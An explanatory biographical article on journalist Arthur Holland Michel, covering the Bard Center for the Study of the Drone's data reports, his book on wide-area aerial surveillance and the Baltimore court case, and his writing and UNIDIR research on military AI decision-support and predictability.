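# Arthur Holland Michel: career and work on drones, surveillance and military AI

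## Career in outline and the Center for the Study of the Drone

Arthur Holland Michel is a Peruvian-born journalist and researcher who writes about drones, surveillance technology and the military use of artificial intelligence. He was in the class of 2013 at Bard College in Annandale-on-Hudson, New York, where he double-majored in historical studies and written arts. As a senior he helped found Bard's Center for the Study of the Drone. He co-directed it from 2012 to 2020, according to the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs' profile page, *Arthur Holland Michel*. His book on aerial surveillance, *Eyes in the Sky*, came out in June 2019. He later studied how military AI fails as a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and he is a former senior fellow of the Carnegie Council. The Atlantic, The Economist and Wired have published his journalism,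 according to Oslo Freedom Forum's *Arthur Holland Michel*.

### Founding and output

The center began as a student project. Holland Michel proposed it to Dan Gettinger, a classmate whose final-year project dealt with drones and the changing nature of war, and in the fall of 2012 the two assembled a team of faculty. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen were then at their height, and the CIA refused to acknowledge them. In *Military and Civilian Implications*, a 2014 essay for Bard College's magazine, the two founders recalled a public debate "immobilized by its own narrowness", which they blamed partly on how few people knew what a drone was.

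They deliberately defined a drone broadly, as a machine that uses sensors to collect information about its surroundings and actuators (motors and other moving parts) to move itself or change those surroundings. This definition includes unmanned submarines, but the center's main data studies dealt with aircraft, many of them small models that anyone could buy.

Carnegie Council calls Holland Michel "the founder" of the Center for the Study of the Drone, but Defense One's *Author Archive* calls him "a founder", which is closer to the record. In a September 2014 press release, Bard College credited the founding to Holland Michel, Gettinger and a group of faculty that included Thomas Keenan, Gregory Moynahan, Roger Berkowitz, Maria Sachiko Cecire, Peter Rosenblum and Keith O'Hara. The center lists Holland Michel and Gettinger, both former students, as founders and Keenan as academic coordinator.

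Much of the center's early work was teaching and public education. O'Hara, a computer scientist, taught a course that the two founders had helped design. Its students programmed unmanned systems and read in the humanities. Bard students and West Point cadets debated whether drones do more good than harm. The center also held seminars and panels and emailed a Weekly Roundup of drone news. In September 2014 it released *The Drone Primer*, a free handbook for general readers on the technology, history, law, strategy and culture of drones, with a portfolio of drone art. From then on, research reports became a larger part of its output. The center stopped active operations in the spring of 2020 and left its website online as an archive.

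For most of those reports, the researchers gathered scattered public records, cleaned them, sorted the entries into categories and counted them. Such a count can show how far and how quickly a technology has spread, but it misses anything that was never recorded and carries over any mistakes in the records.

### Drones near aircraft

*Drone Sightings and Close Encounters* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2015) covers 921 drone incidents from December 2013 to September 2015. It draws on reports from the Department of the Interior and more than 1,000 reports from pilots and air traffic controllers released by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA released a first batch in November 2014, after requests from newspapers, and a second in August 2015, after an employee leaked several hundred reports to The Washington Post. Gettinger and Holland Michel removed duplicates and cases in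 which a drone had not interfered with other aircraft. They also corrected errors, such as an incident near the airport of Providence, Rhode Island (PVD) that was filed under Plovdiv, Bulgaria (PDV).

Each incident counted as either a "sighting" or a "close encounter". It was a close encounter if the drone came within 500 feet of the aircraft, or if the pilot declared a near midair collision, took evasive action, or used language that suggested dangerous closeness ("almost hit", for example). By this standard, 327 incidents (35.5 percent) were close encounters. In 51 of them the reported distance was 50 feet or less, and in 28 the pilot maneuvered to avoid the drone. Nine in ten incidents with a reported altitude occurred above 400 feet, the legal ceiling for the drones.

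Gettinger and Holland Michel wrote in the summary that a majority of all incidents happened within five miles of an airport. That holds for the 665 reports that gave a distance, of which 391 were within five miles, but the other 256 reports gave no distance.

The larger dispute was over the word "close". The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), the largest association of American model aircraft hobbyists, had already found near misses in only 3.5 percent of the reports released in August 2015. When the FAA published another 582 reports in March 2016, both sides counted again. In *Analysis of New Drone Incident Reports*, Holland Michel and Gettinger (2016) cut the set to 519 incidents and applied their four conditions. The AMA answered with *An Analysis of the FAA's March 2016 UAS Sightings* (2016), where "UAS" stands for unmanned aircraft systems.

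| Data | Close encounters, by the center's count | Near misses, by the AMA's count |
|---|---|---|
| Reports up to summer 2015 (overlapping samples) | 327 of 921 (35.5%) | 27 of 764 (3.5%) |
| FAA release of March 2016 | 188 of 519 (36.2%) | 19 of 582 (3.3%) |

The center's and the AMA's counts from the same release differed tenfold, mostly because they treated pilots' distance estimates differently. Of the center's 188 close encounters, 167 had a stated distance of 500 feet or less. The AMA looked for explicit words such as "near miss" and gave a stated distance no weight of its own, so a pilot's estimate of, say, 300 feet did not count as a near miss unless the pilot described it that way.

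The AMA objected that Bard had invented its own criteria from "a variety of subjective factors", whereas its own reviewers relied on what pilots had written. The objection is partly fair, because deciding whether a pilot's language sounds alarmed takes judgment. But the 500-foot line came from FAA guidance on near midair collisions, and the AMA's reviewers also used judgment when they counted phrases such as "a fairly close encounter" among their 19. The AMA also had an interest in the result, since any new rules would apply to its members.

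Gettinger and Holland Michel had given their reasons in the original report, which discussed the AMA's first analysis. The FAA had no definition of a near miss between a drone and a manned aircraft. Its rule assumed two trained pilots, each able to see and avoid the other, and a hobbyist on the ground may be able to do neither. Gettinger and Holland Michel therefore used the British Airprox Board, which investigates near misses case by case, as a model. In one case, a crew estimated that a drone was about 300 meters away. The board's members reasoned that if the crew could see that the drone was black and white with four rotors, it had probably been closer.

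That is a decent argument for reading reports in context, but it does not help with the harder problem of whether the object was a drone at all. An FAA spokesman quoted by the AMA conceded that most pilot reports "can't be verified", because drones typically do not show up on radar. The AMA found 12 references to balloons or possible balloons in the March 2016 release, and at least two events in which a pilot reported a drone while passengers or airport staff saw balloons. The center had excluded a few balloon reports, but it could only catch cases in which someone had recorded the doubt. The 2015 database includes a sighting at 29,000 feet, where a hobbyist's quadcopter is an unlikely explanation.

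The center was closer to right than the AMA about the trend in sightings. The AMA thought they were declining after a peak in August 2015. Holland Michel and Gettinger had pointed out that reports also fell the winter before, and that each month from August 2015 to January 2016 had about three times as many incidents as the same month a year earlier. The FAA then logged 1,274 reports from February to September 2016, against 874 in the same months of 2015, the magazine Safety+Health reported. The increase did not measure the danger, however. The agency had confirmed none of the suspected collisions among the reports, and some turned out to be bird strikes. In a later analysis, which the pilots' association AOPA described in *Drone spotting*, 16 percent of drones were within 500 feet of an aircraft, and the distance was unknown in 68 percent of cases.

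Reported drone sightings are still hard to verify. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 601 reports near American airports for April to June 2026, about the same as the 617 a year earlier. That June, a United Airlines crew reported a possible drone on the approach to Newark, but the FAA found no evidence of one. Three days later, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone near Kennedy airport, but inspectors found no damage to the jet.

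### Police and emergency agencies

Police drone ownership is easier to establish than near misses between drones and planes, because purchases appear in FAA registrations and waivers, council minutes, contracts and local news stories. The Center for the Study of the Drone used these sources to count "public safety" agencies with drones. In April 2017, its *Drones at Home* series reported at least 347 state and local police, fire and emergency units with drones. *Public Safety Drones* (Gettinger, 2018) counted 910, and *Public Safety Drones, 3rd Edition* (Gettinger, 2020) counted 1,578, 70 percent of them in law enforcement. Gettinger wrote both later editions, and Holland Michel edited them.

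The increase from 347 to 910 overstates the growth. For the 2018 edition, Gettinger had a new source, a list of agencies with FAA flight authorizations that the FAA had released after a freedom of information request by the website MuckRock. He found departments that had owned drones before 2017 but that the first count had missed. After he approximately dated most of the programs, 406 had started by the end of 2016 and 334 more began in 2017, which is still a rise of 82 percent. The first count had therefore missed at least about 60 agencies.

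In 2018 only 338 public safety agencies owned manned aircraft, and just 80 of those also had drones. City police forces with manned aircraft employed 2,409 people on average, compared with 272 for those with drones. Aerial cameras had reached departments that had never had their own aircraft. Drones were cheap, with a median equipment cost of $12,000 in the 2020 edition, and often came from outside the normal budget. Of the 283 agencies whose drones Gettinger could trace to a source, only 32 had budgeted for them, while 118 had received them as donations, which may never come up in a vote on spending.

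Gettinger called the tally "a barometer" of adoption and acknowledged that it left out federal agencies, undisclosed programs, and departments that borrowed a drone or hired someone to fly one. It counted ownership, so it didn't show how often a department flew, over whom, or whether the flights did any harm or good. The Chinese manufacturer DJI and the Open Society Foundations helped pay for the project. DJI was also the dominant brand in the data, used by 924 agencies. The center said it kept sole control of the research. The 2018 edition named the agencies, so outsiders could check the entries.

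These figures are now out of date. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 registered drones as of November 2025. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies held the waivers they need to send automated drones to emergency calls, according to the digital rights group EFF.

### The counter-drone market

Holland Michel wrote the center's 2019 survey of products that detect drones or bring them down. Gettinger edited it and helped with the database. The products find a drone by radar, by its radio signals, by camera or by the sound of its motors. They stop it by jamming its radio or satellite link, by taking over its controls with a false signal, or by physical means such as nets, lasers and projectiles. The Open Society Foundations and a Peace Research Institute Oslo program funded by the Norwegian defense ministry paid for the survey.

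*Counter-Drone Systems* (Holland Michel, 2019) lists 537 products from 277 firms and partnerships in 38 countries, based on news stories, brochures and press releases. The first edition, from February 2018, had 235 products, and a 2015 market survey by Sandia National Laboratories had found about a dozen. Holland Michel warned against treating the difference between the two editions as pure growth, because he had dropped 24 products that no longer seemed active and a few of the new entries had apparently been on sale before the first edition came out.

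A bigger weakness is that the database includes products because they are marketed, whether or not they work. Holland Michel knew this and asked manufacturers how their products had performed in real use, but none would give details. American security officials told him on background that a large proportion of the systems offered to the government did not perform as advertised. The count is therefore good evidence of commercial interest but very little evidence that the products protect against drones. Jamming was the most common method, used by 259 of the 362 products able to stop a drone. Jamming a radio link has no effect on a drone that flies without one, and Holland Michel described research into aircraft that could also navigate without satellite signals.

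To assess whether the systems worked, he used interviews, test results and simple arithmetic rather than the database. If a security team at a public event can identify a drone at 750 meters, and the drone approaches at 15 meters per second, an ordinary speed for a commercial model, the team has less than 50 seconds to decide whether it is a threat and whether stopping it would endanger the crowd. An official told him that at the 2019 Super Bowl, an FBI team was "seconds away" from acting against a drone that turned out to belong to an authorized film crew.

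## Journalism and the book Eyes in the Sky

Holland Michel spent most of four years interviewing people for his book *Eyes in the Sky*. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published it, according to Kirkus Reviews. The book is about wide-area surveillance, which means filming a whole town or district continuously from the air so that an analyst can follow any vehicle or person forwards or backwards in time. The Pentagon's best-known system of this kind is Gorgon Stare, which flies on a drone.

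### From a film to the battlefield

Holland Michel told the story behind the system in a June 2019 talk, transcribed by Carnegie Council (2019). The story begins with *Enemy of the State*, a 1998 thriller in which the National Security Agency hunts a lawyer with a satellite that can follow him anywhere. A man who worked at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California saw the film, rushed home and left his supervisor a message: "I have a great idea. Call me." His team had no satellite, so they strapped a few digital video cameras together and put them on a helicopter. They wanted to watch suspected nuclear sites in places like Syria, but government agencies showed little interest.

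That changed when roadside bombs in Iraq led the CIA to ask JASON, a secretive group of civilian scientists who advise the government, to study the problem. The group looked first at armor and ways of disabling bombs from a distance, then at ways of finding the people who planted them. A CIA official who had visited Livermore brought along one of its engineers, John Marion. When a scientist wished aloud for a way to watch a whole city at once, Marion stood up and said he had one. The CIA immediately backed the project, and a couple of years later the first system was flying in Iraq.

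Holland Michel said that nobody had disclosed the link to the film before his book. Such a neat story deserves some caution because it relies on what the participants remembered many years later, but little else in his account depends on it.

### How Gorgon Stare works

Gorgon Stare joins the pictures from many cameras into one. The host of the Carnegie Council talk described a spherical array of nine cameras. Holland Michel credited the enormous view to tiny cameras developed for cellphones, which engineers could combine in large numbers, and to game-console processors that could handle the imagery. Salon's *A new book reveals just how sophisticated surveillance has become* (2019) describes a camera that can spot an object six inches wide from 25,000 feet. At that resolution a person is little more than a dot. Holland Michel says a dot is enough because an analyst only needs to learn where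 it went and can then use another camera for a close look.

The continuous recording matters more than the sharpness because nobody has to know in advance where to look. After an explosion, an analyst rewinds the footage to the moment when someone planted the bomb, then traces that person back to where they came from and forward to where they went. The analyst then follows other vehicles that stopped at either address to their next stops, building a map of the insurgent network for troops to act on. But a shared address is weak evidence, because relatives and delivery drivers stop at houses too, and each step outwards brings in more of them.

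Doing this by hand is slow. As one source told Holland Michel, "it takes a million people to watch a million people." Engineers were working on software that would let an analyst click on a vehicle and see everywhere it had been, along with every vehicle associated with it. They also wanted software that would flag suspicious driving, such as aimless circling or sudden U-turns, before a crime took place. On his way to a company developing such a product, Holland Michel got lost and drove in just the way it would have flagged. Lost drivers far outnumber people on their way to an assault, so even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag lost drivers. In 2019, he said, nobody had yet fully automated these systems.

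The first cameras weighed more than 1,000 pounds, but by 2019 a 30-pound system could do the same job. One engineer told Holland Michel that 76 small drones could cover all of Manhattan. Small drones cannot stay up for long, as Holland Michel acknowledged in the same talk, so constant coverage would take many more.

### Access and secrecy

Holland Michel said that everyone he approached agreed to talk because they had known from the start that the technology was dangerous and would need controls. He also read documents, including a Pentagon surveillance manual, and watched the equipment at work. One engineer took him up in a private plane that carried a wide-area camera.

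His best access was in Baltimore. In 2016 he visited the operations center of Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio company that was secretly filming the city for its police. He sat at the back of a briefing he was not supposed to attend, while an analyst showed detectives how the company had followed a group of killers away from a daytime shooting. One detective called it the best briefing on an investigation he had ever seen. On the second day Holland Michel walked out onto a street he had just zoomed in on. The plane was too high to see, and although his access meant that he knew about it, the people around him probably did not. He said this felt wrong to him.

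A visit like this is strong evidence that a system exists, of what it can see and of how the police use it, but one impressive briefing does not establish a success rate. Holland Michel had less evidence about the military systems. The operations were classified, and nobody would tell him how many insurgents the cameras had helped to catch or how many American lives they had saved. His best figure was for Blue Devil, a fleet of four aircraft in Afghanistan credited with the killing or capture of 1,200 suspected insurgents in three years. He called the number staggering, but it does not separate the cameras' contribution from that of troops and other intelligence, and some of the 1,200 suspects may not have been insurgents.

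*All Activities Monitored*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, opens with a less careful account, in which Iraqi insurgents around 2006 were dying whatever precautions they took, as if gods were watching from above. The public record is too thin to show how much the cameras contributed to those deaths.

### The argument over American cities

Holland Michel took the case for police use of wide-area aerial surveillance seriously. He had once seen four people shoot a young man at a Brooklyn intersection at about three in the morning, and the police never found them. A wide-area recording could have shown where the four came from and where they went. In Baltimore, aerial footage helped someone whose house the police had searched. The warrant described people coming and going all the time, but the footage showed only a couple of visitors once or twice a week. Holland Michel also described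 uses outside policing, such as finding people stranded on rooftops after a hurricane.

Ross McNutt, the former Air Force officer who founded Persistent Surveillance Systems, said that his planes could cut a city's murder rate by 20 to 30 percent by solving and deterring crimes, the Pulitzer Center reported. He had tested the technology over Compton, California, in 2012, and by 2019 he wanted to record another major city for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Mass Surveillance Is Coming to a City Near You* (2019). After the secret Baltimore flights ended, he and a local resident, Archie Williams, campaigned to bring the plane back. Technical.ly reported that they now presented it as a deterrent to police misconduct as well as to crime. In a poll of 500 Baltimore residents in late 2019, more than 70 percent favored the idea.

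Holland Michel countered that people who know they may be under watch will look over their shoulders at a protest or a place of worship, and that anyone who stole the recordings could follow protesters home. To show how little stood in the way of abuse, he described an engineer who needed no special permission to fly his own camera plane over the 2014 protests that followed the police shooting of Michael Brown near St. Louis. The engineer told him that he was only testing tracking software, but had also called the protesters "thugs" and said that he would have reported anything worrying to the police. In 2019, Holland Michel also wrote for The Atlantic about military-style surveillance being tested in American cities.

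He wanted laws that would allow such systems only under strict conditions. Each login would leave a record of who looked at what and for how long. Someone would always be accountable for the recordings, so that nobody could secretly add a few dots to incriminate a person. People would have a right to see footage of themselves and challenge it. He also wanted rules for face recognition, since a dense network of street cameras that recognize faces can track someone across a city without a plane. Most of these rules govern recordings that already exist and leave open whether the police should record everyone in the first place.

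Reviewers mostly admired the book. Sharon Weinberger ranked it "among the best" on its subject in a Nature review quoted on the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Staff Book* page. Kirkus Reviews called the account disturbing. Both Kirkus and Salon highlighted its forecast that most major developed cities will someday live under some form of wide-area surveillance. This is the book's weakest claim, because it has no date and "some form" could include ordinary street cameras on a shared network.

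### Baltimore's planes in court

The 2016 flights were possible because John Arnold, a Texas billionaire, paid for them. Like many of the police drones in the center's counts, they were a gift, so the police did not have to ask the mayor or the city council for approval. The public found out in August 2016, and the outcry ended the program.

In December 2019 the police openly announced a second program with the same company. The details here come from *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit's federal appeals ruling on the program. Arnold's philanthropic organization paid again, with an initial request of about $3.7 million, but this time a city board voted on the contract. For six months in 2020, planes photographed about 32 square miles once a second, covering around 90 percent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day. Although the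 technology required neither limit, the contract restricted flights to daylight and images to one pixel per person or vehicle. The planes would therefore have missed a nighttime shooting like the one in Brooklyn.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued over the surveillance system before the flights began. The Intercept (2020) described the system as able to track the outdoor movements of all 600,000 residents. The plaintiffs, community activists, argued that the program violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. A divided panel of appeals judges initially ruled against them in November 2020, reasoning that the cameras followed only "pixelated dots" and that short-term tracking of someone's public movements did not invade their privacy, according to the legal blog post *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021).

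On June 24, 2021, the full court reversed that decision by eight votes to seven. Chief Judge Roger Gregory wrote that looking at the data was a search, because it let police draw conclusions from the whole of a person's movements, and that looking at it without a warrant was unconstitutional. Judge Paul Niemeyer called the opinion the most stunning judicial overreach he had witnessed in 31 years on the court, the Maryland State Bar Association reported.

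Much of the dispute was over whether a dot in the footage is anonymous. The contract allowed the company to connect its footage to the police's street cameras, license plate readers and gunshot detectors, and the company's reports could include ground-level pictures from cameras a suspect had passed. Holland Michel had described this step in 2019, when he said an analyst could follow the dot and then switch to another camera. In *There Are Spying Eyes Everywhere*, a Wired feature published a few months before the ruling, Holland Michel (2021) asked what happens when all these data streams are fused into one.

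After the ruling, his 2019 statement that no law stood in the way of these flights was no longer true. But in the same talk he had pointed to *Carpenter*, a Supreme Court decision that limited police access to historical phone location records, and said there would be a reasonable case for extending it to aerial images, which the appeals court later did.

His reporting on data storage held up especially well. In 2016 the city was supposed to delete surveillance footage within 30 days unless it related to an investigation. Holland Michel noticed that when every frame shows the whole city, every day's footage contains some crime, so the police could keep all of it. In 2020 the police promised to delete unanalyzed images after 45 days. Auditors from the Policing Project at New York University found that the company kept everything for the first three months. After that, it kept a full day's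 images whenever the police asked about a case from that day and the planes had caught something relevant, which meant most days. By the end there were 6.7 million images, and the police and the company kept 14.2 percent of them after a mass deletion in January 2021. The episode is also evidence against relying too heavily on rules for handling data, as Holland Michel's proposals do, because the 45-day limit failed even during a trial that had its own auditors.

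The flights did not show whether the planes reduce crime. They contributed to about 200 investigations, about 150 of which were still open in early 2021, and the court described the results as mixed. Brandon Scott, who had called the planes "a gimmick" as city council president, became mayor in December 2020, and the city ended the contract two months later.

The decision is also limited in scope. ABA Journal's *Spy plane surveillance violates Fourth Amendment, en banc appeals court rules* reports that an ACLU lawyer said the Constitution now forbade such surveillance, whereas Gregory wrote that the court was only insisting on warrants, not opposing new police technology. In practice the two readings are close, since it is hard to imagine a valid warrant to track a whole city. But the ruling binds only Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, and it restrains only the government.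 An engineer who is not working for the police is as free to film a protest from his own plane as he was in 2014.

How far the Baltimore ruling applies to cameras on the ground is now in dispute. Courthouse News' *Judge holds Norfolk’s license plate reader use constitutional* reported that a federal judge upheld the use of the readers in Norfolk, Virginia, in January 2026. The judge applied the Baltimore ruling but found that Norfolk's cameras do not capture all of people's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. The plaintiffs appealed. In a brief of April 20, 2026, described in the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, civil liberties groups stressed that the readers feed sprawling, interconnected databases. The case raises a similar question to Holland Michel's Wired feature, because each camera records only a fragment and the privacy problem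 arises when someone combines the fragments.

Police aircraft have meanwhile spread in a different form from the one the book forecast. Ludwig's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* (2026) reports that hundreds of local departments have permission to fly drones that navigate with AI. Baltimore County, which borders the city of Baltimore, is expanding a program that sends camera drones to emergency calls, WCBM's *Call 911 in Baltimore County?* (2026) reports. A drone sent out after a call can follow a suspect once it arrives, but it has no footage of what happened earlier.

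### Software that advises on whom to shoot

In *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Holland Michel (2023) examined decision-support systems, which analyze data and advise a human, for example on what to strike, but leave the decision to that person. Diplomats had spent close to a decade on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, but he thought such weapons had probably not yet been put to real use. Decision-support systems were already spreading.

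The article opens with two imagined scenes. In the first, a soldier on a rooftop scans a building with laundry on its balconies while his team prepares to cross open ground below. A red box appears in his gunsight around a silhouette in a window. He cannot see the figure clearly, but the sight has been good at spotting enemies before, so he takes aim. In the second, a chatbot tells a commander that a truck has entered a block where the enemy may be preparing to launch rockets. It has already told the artillery unit most likely to hit the truck to take aim. It reports that none of the nearby buildings is civilian, though nobody has checked this by hand. The truck is backing into a narrow passage, and the commander has a few moments to press a button marked "APPROVE FIRE ORDER."

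Most of the pieces of these scenes had counterparts in products that companies and armies were already showing or using.

| System | What it does | Basis for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Computerized gunsights from Elbit and Smartshooter | Mark possible targets with a red box | Companies' publicity and demonstration videos |
| Fire Weaver, from the Israeli company Rafael | Finds enemy positions, picks the unit best placed to fire and puts a crosshair in its sights; the human chooses "Approve" or "Abort" | Company materials and a video |
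| GIS Arta, used by Ukraine's army | Matches Russian targets with artillery units, reportedly cutting a 20-minute process to one minute | A report in The Times of London |
| Artificial Intelligence Platform, from the American company Palantir | Warns of enemy movements, suggests sending a drone and proposes three plans of attack | Company demonstration on YouTube |
| URSA, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA | Uses robots and drones to look for ambushes in cities | Interview with the head of its ethics advisory group |

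As the last column shows, much of this evidence came from the sellers. Holland Michel checked some of it with people who had reason to be skeptical. Gregory Allen, an architect of the Pentagon's AI policies, told him that GIS Arta was "just traditional software." Holland Michel had more trouble finding out what the American military itself was doing. In 2021 the Air Force secretary said that the service had used AI algorithms in a live "kill chain," the series of steps that leads to a strike. A spokesperson told Holland Michel that it had not, and declined to discuss any later use. The Pentagon had also exempted Project Maven, its program for recognizing targets in drone video, from freedom of information requests.

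Even the published specifications show why the rooftop scene is difficult. Elbit says its gunsight can detect a human target at 1,900 feet but identify one only at 390 feet, according to Popular Science's *This high-tech gunsight could allow soldiers to shoot around corners, Matrix-style*. Between those distances, the soldier may know that someone is there without knowing who it is.

Some developers tried to make users slow down. On the advice of its ethics group, the URSA team had the software label people "persons of interest" and never "threats." The group also rejected a version for soldiers to wear on their wrists, because soldiers under fire would not have time to question what it showed. Courtney Bowman, a Palantir executive, told Holland Michel that software should sometimes make users find a second source before acting, but the company's demonstration did not appear to require this.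 But most of the pressure was to act faster. The US Army said that in live tests it had cut its targeting cycle from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

Holland Michel then asked who is to blame if the silhouette was a child. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, gave the traditional answer, that the person who fires is responsible. But the soldier is supposed to distrust a machine that is usually right, and if he hesitates when it is right, his teammates may die and he is blamed for that too. The scholar M.C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," who absorbs the blame and shields everyone further up the chain of command. Carol Smith, who helped write AI guidelines for the Pentagon, wanted responsibility spread among everyone involved. The law professor Rebecca Crootof thought this unlikely, because American law generally protects defense contractors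 from liability and few people are held accountable for accidents in war even now.

Holland Michel did not name a culprit. He concluded that having a human press the button is not enough, because each task passed to the machine leaves the human responsible for less of the decision. He conceded that AI might reduce civilian deaths, although nobody had shown that it did, and suggested that using calculation to choose when a person dies might be wrong even if it did. That suggestion is a moral intuition that his reporting could not prove. The evidence is much better for his practical claim that these systems make it harder to say who decided. He ended by asking, without answering, where the line should be.

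## Research for UNIDIR on how military AI fails

In 2020 and 2021, Holland Michel was an associate researcher in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme. His research there, meant for diplomats, dealt with a problem he later wrote about, that of soldiers who have to distrust a machine that is usually right. The UN General Assembly established UNIDIR as an autonomous institution to do independent research on disarmament, arms control and international security. It is based in Geneva and relies on voluntary contributions. Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft supported his programme.

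He wrote two reports for UNIDIR, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) and *Known Unknowns* (2021). Their main audience was the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, where government delegations discuss possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *The Black Box, Unlocked* came out during one of the group's sessions, as *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* notes. Holland Michel said he wanted to clear up confusion by "bridging the science with the policy", according to UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020).

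Both reports analyze existing technical and legal literature, and Holland Michel ran no experiments or weapons tests for them. Work of this kind can show that a type of failure is possible or that a proposed rule is ambiguous, but not how often a particular weapon would fail or whether a soldier would do better.

### What "predictable" means

Most governments in the talks want autonomous weapons to be predictable, but the word can mean several things. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel separated three properties:

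- Technical predictability is how far a system performs in use as it did in testing.
- Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate its individual actions.
- Outcome predictability is how far people can anticipate the effects of using it.

His example was a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. The drone may be extremely reliable, and its commander may be right to expect a good map, but nobody can predict which way it will turn because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Even when a system's actions are predictable, their effects can be a surprise. An interceptor might destroy an incoming missile as planned, and the debris might still land on a village.

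A reliable system can still fail unpredictably, because reliability is an average. If a system correctly identifies 99 percent of vehicles, it will get about ten out of 1,000 wrong, but the operator cannot tell from that figure which ten. If the errors have a common cause, such as fog, they may all happen on the same morning, after months in which the operator has learned to stop checking.

The distinction matters for any law that uses the word "unpredictable". In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and Holland Michel applied his analysis to it in an online thread. If "unpredictable" meant that nobody could foresee every action, the ban would cover all autonomous weapons, because he held that they all have some operational unpredictability. The Red Cross was mainly concerned with weapons whose effects people could not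 sufficiently predict. That test is more workable, but governments would still have to agree on how much predictability is sufficient.

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, objected that the tunnel example proves little. A commander who sends soldiers into a tunnel cannot know exactly what they will do either. Even a simple computer program with a fixed response to each input is unpredictable in this sense if nobody knows which inputs it will get. Wood thought the useful question was whether people could predict what a system would do if they knew what it would encounter.

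Wood is right about the tunnels, which are the main source of uncertainty in the example. But his question is also hard to answer for many AI systems, because a machine-learning system can respond to an unfamiliar object in ways its developers would not have guessed, even if someone had described the object to them beforehand.

### Understanding depends on who is looking

Holland Michel defined understandability relative to a particular person in a particular situation. An engineer with a week to study the logs may understand a decision that confuses a soldier with five seconds to act on it. The same soldier might follow what one drone is doing but lose track of six. The interface also matters, since a red box around a figure conveys less than a display that also shows how uncertain the identification is.

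This is why he doubted that one threshold could suit every weapon. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a short overview of the institute's studies for the expert group, wrote that neither predictability nor understandability is static or universally measurable. A gun that shoots down missiles may need less of either to be acceptable over open sea than near a crowded street. People also need to understand different things at different times. Testers need to know before an attack how a weapon might fail, and investigators need to know afterwards why it acted as it did.

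His recommendations included a common vocabulary, more study of what makes a given level of each quality appropriate, and standardized metrics for grading both qualities. Such metrics are hard to reconcile with the claim that the qualities are not universally measurable. They could still work for one type of weapon, in one role, with operators who have a certain amount of training. But this would require many separate tests, and a government that ran its own could choose conditions that favored its weapon.

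Wood argued that software that explains an AI's decisions, a popular answer to opaque AI, would help designers and accident investigators much more than soldiers. Many existing autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain no AI at all, and a soldier only needs to know when they work. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody will read its explanations. If someone is supervising it, the explanations may be too long to use in combat or too short to be accurate.

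Explanations can also mislead. Wood cited an image-recognition system that identified a Siberian husky in a photograph and produced a heat map of the parts of the image it had relied on. The system's map of the evidence that the dog was a flute looked almost the same. Holland Michel had discussed this case in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, so he and Wood disagree less about explanations than the objection to the tunnel example might suggest.

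Wood preferred to have soldiers train for a long time with one system, as dog handlers do with their dogs. Wood (2026) developed this idea in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, arguing that calling people "handlers" instead of "users" makes it clearer that they are responsible for what happens. He accepted that systems that adapt to their surroundings will probably always be somewhat unpredictable. Long experience would teach a handler about the faults a system has already shown, but it would help much less with faults that have never appeared, which are the subject of *Known Unknowns*.

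### Failures that nobody can list in advance

In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argued that autonomous systems, which act on data they collect as they go, perform as intended only if those data are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data their developers used. Such data are hard to collect in war, because conditions are harsh and change quickly and the enemy has every reason to interfere. The battlefield will therefore always be more varied than the data used to develop a system, and the system will not always perform as well as it did in testing. Some failures are certain, but nobody can foresee what form they will take.

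The argument is sound for many systems over a long time, but it does not show that any particular mission will go wrong. A short mission in familiar conditions might well go as planned.

Spazian and colleagues listed four common data problems. All the examples below, except the one about smoke, come from Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*.

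- Incomplete data: a weapon that is only supposed to attack unoccupied machines hits people because it has collected too little information about a building.
- Low-quality data: smoke blurs the picture from a camera.
- False data: an enemy feeds a scout robot the wrong location, and it marks a dangerous street as safe.
- Data unlike the training data: a camera that learned in desert glare misreads the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning.

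Real systems have made such errors too. In October 2020, an executive at a military sensor company presented an algorithm that he said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Popular Science reported that in his own video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets.

Holland Michel gave the magazine an example of how an error could spread. Bad data or enemy deception could lead a reconnaissance drone to rate an area as very unlikely to contain civilians, and soldiers could then attack based on that rating. They "wouldn't necessarily know that it was faulty", he said, and might have no time to check.

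International humanitarian law requires attackers to take precautions and to weigh the harm they expect to civilians against the military advantage. The soldiers in this example might do both in good faith and still reach the wrong answer because their initial estimate was false. If they expect one civilian in a building that holds thirty, an attack that looks proportionate to them may not be. The drone did not choose a target or fire, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the deaths. The problem is just as serious for decision-support systems, which Holland Michel discussed in his MIT Technology Review article and in a later report for the Red Cross.

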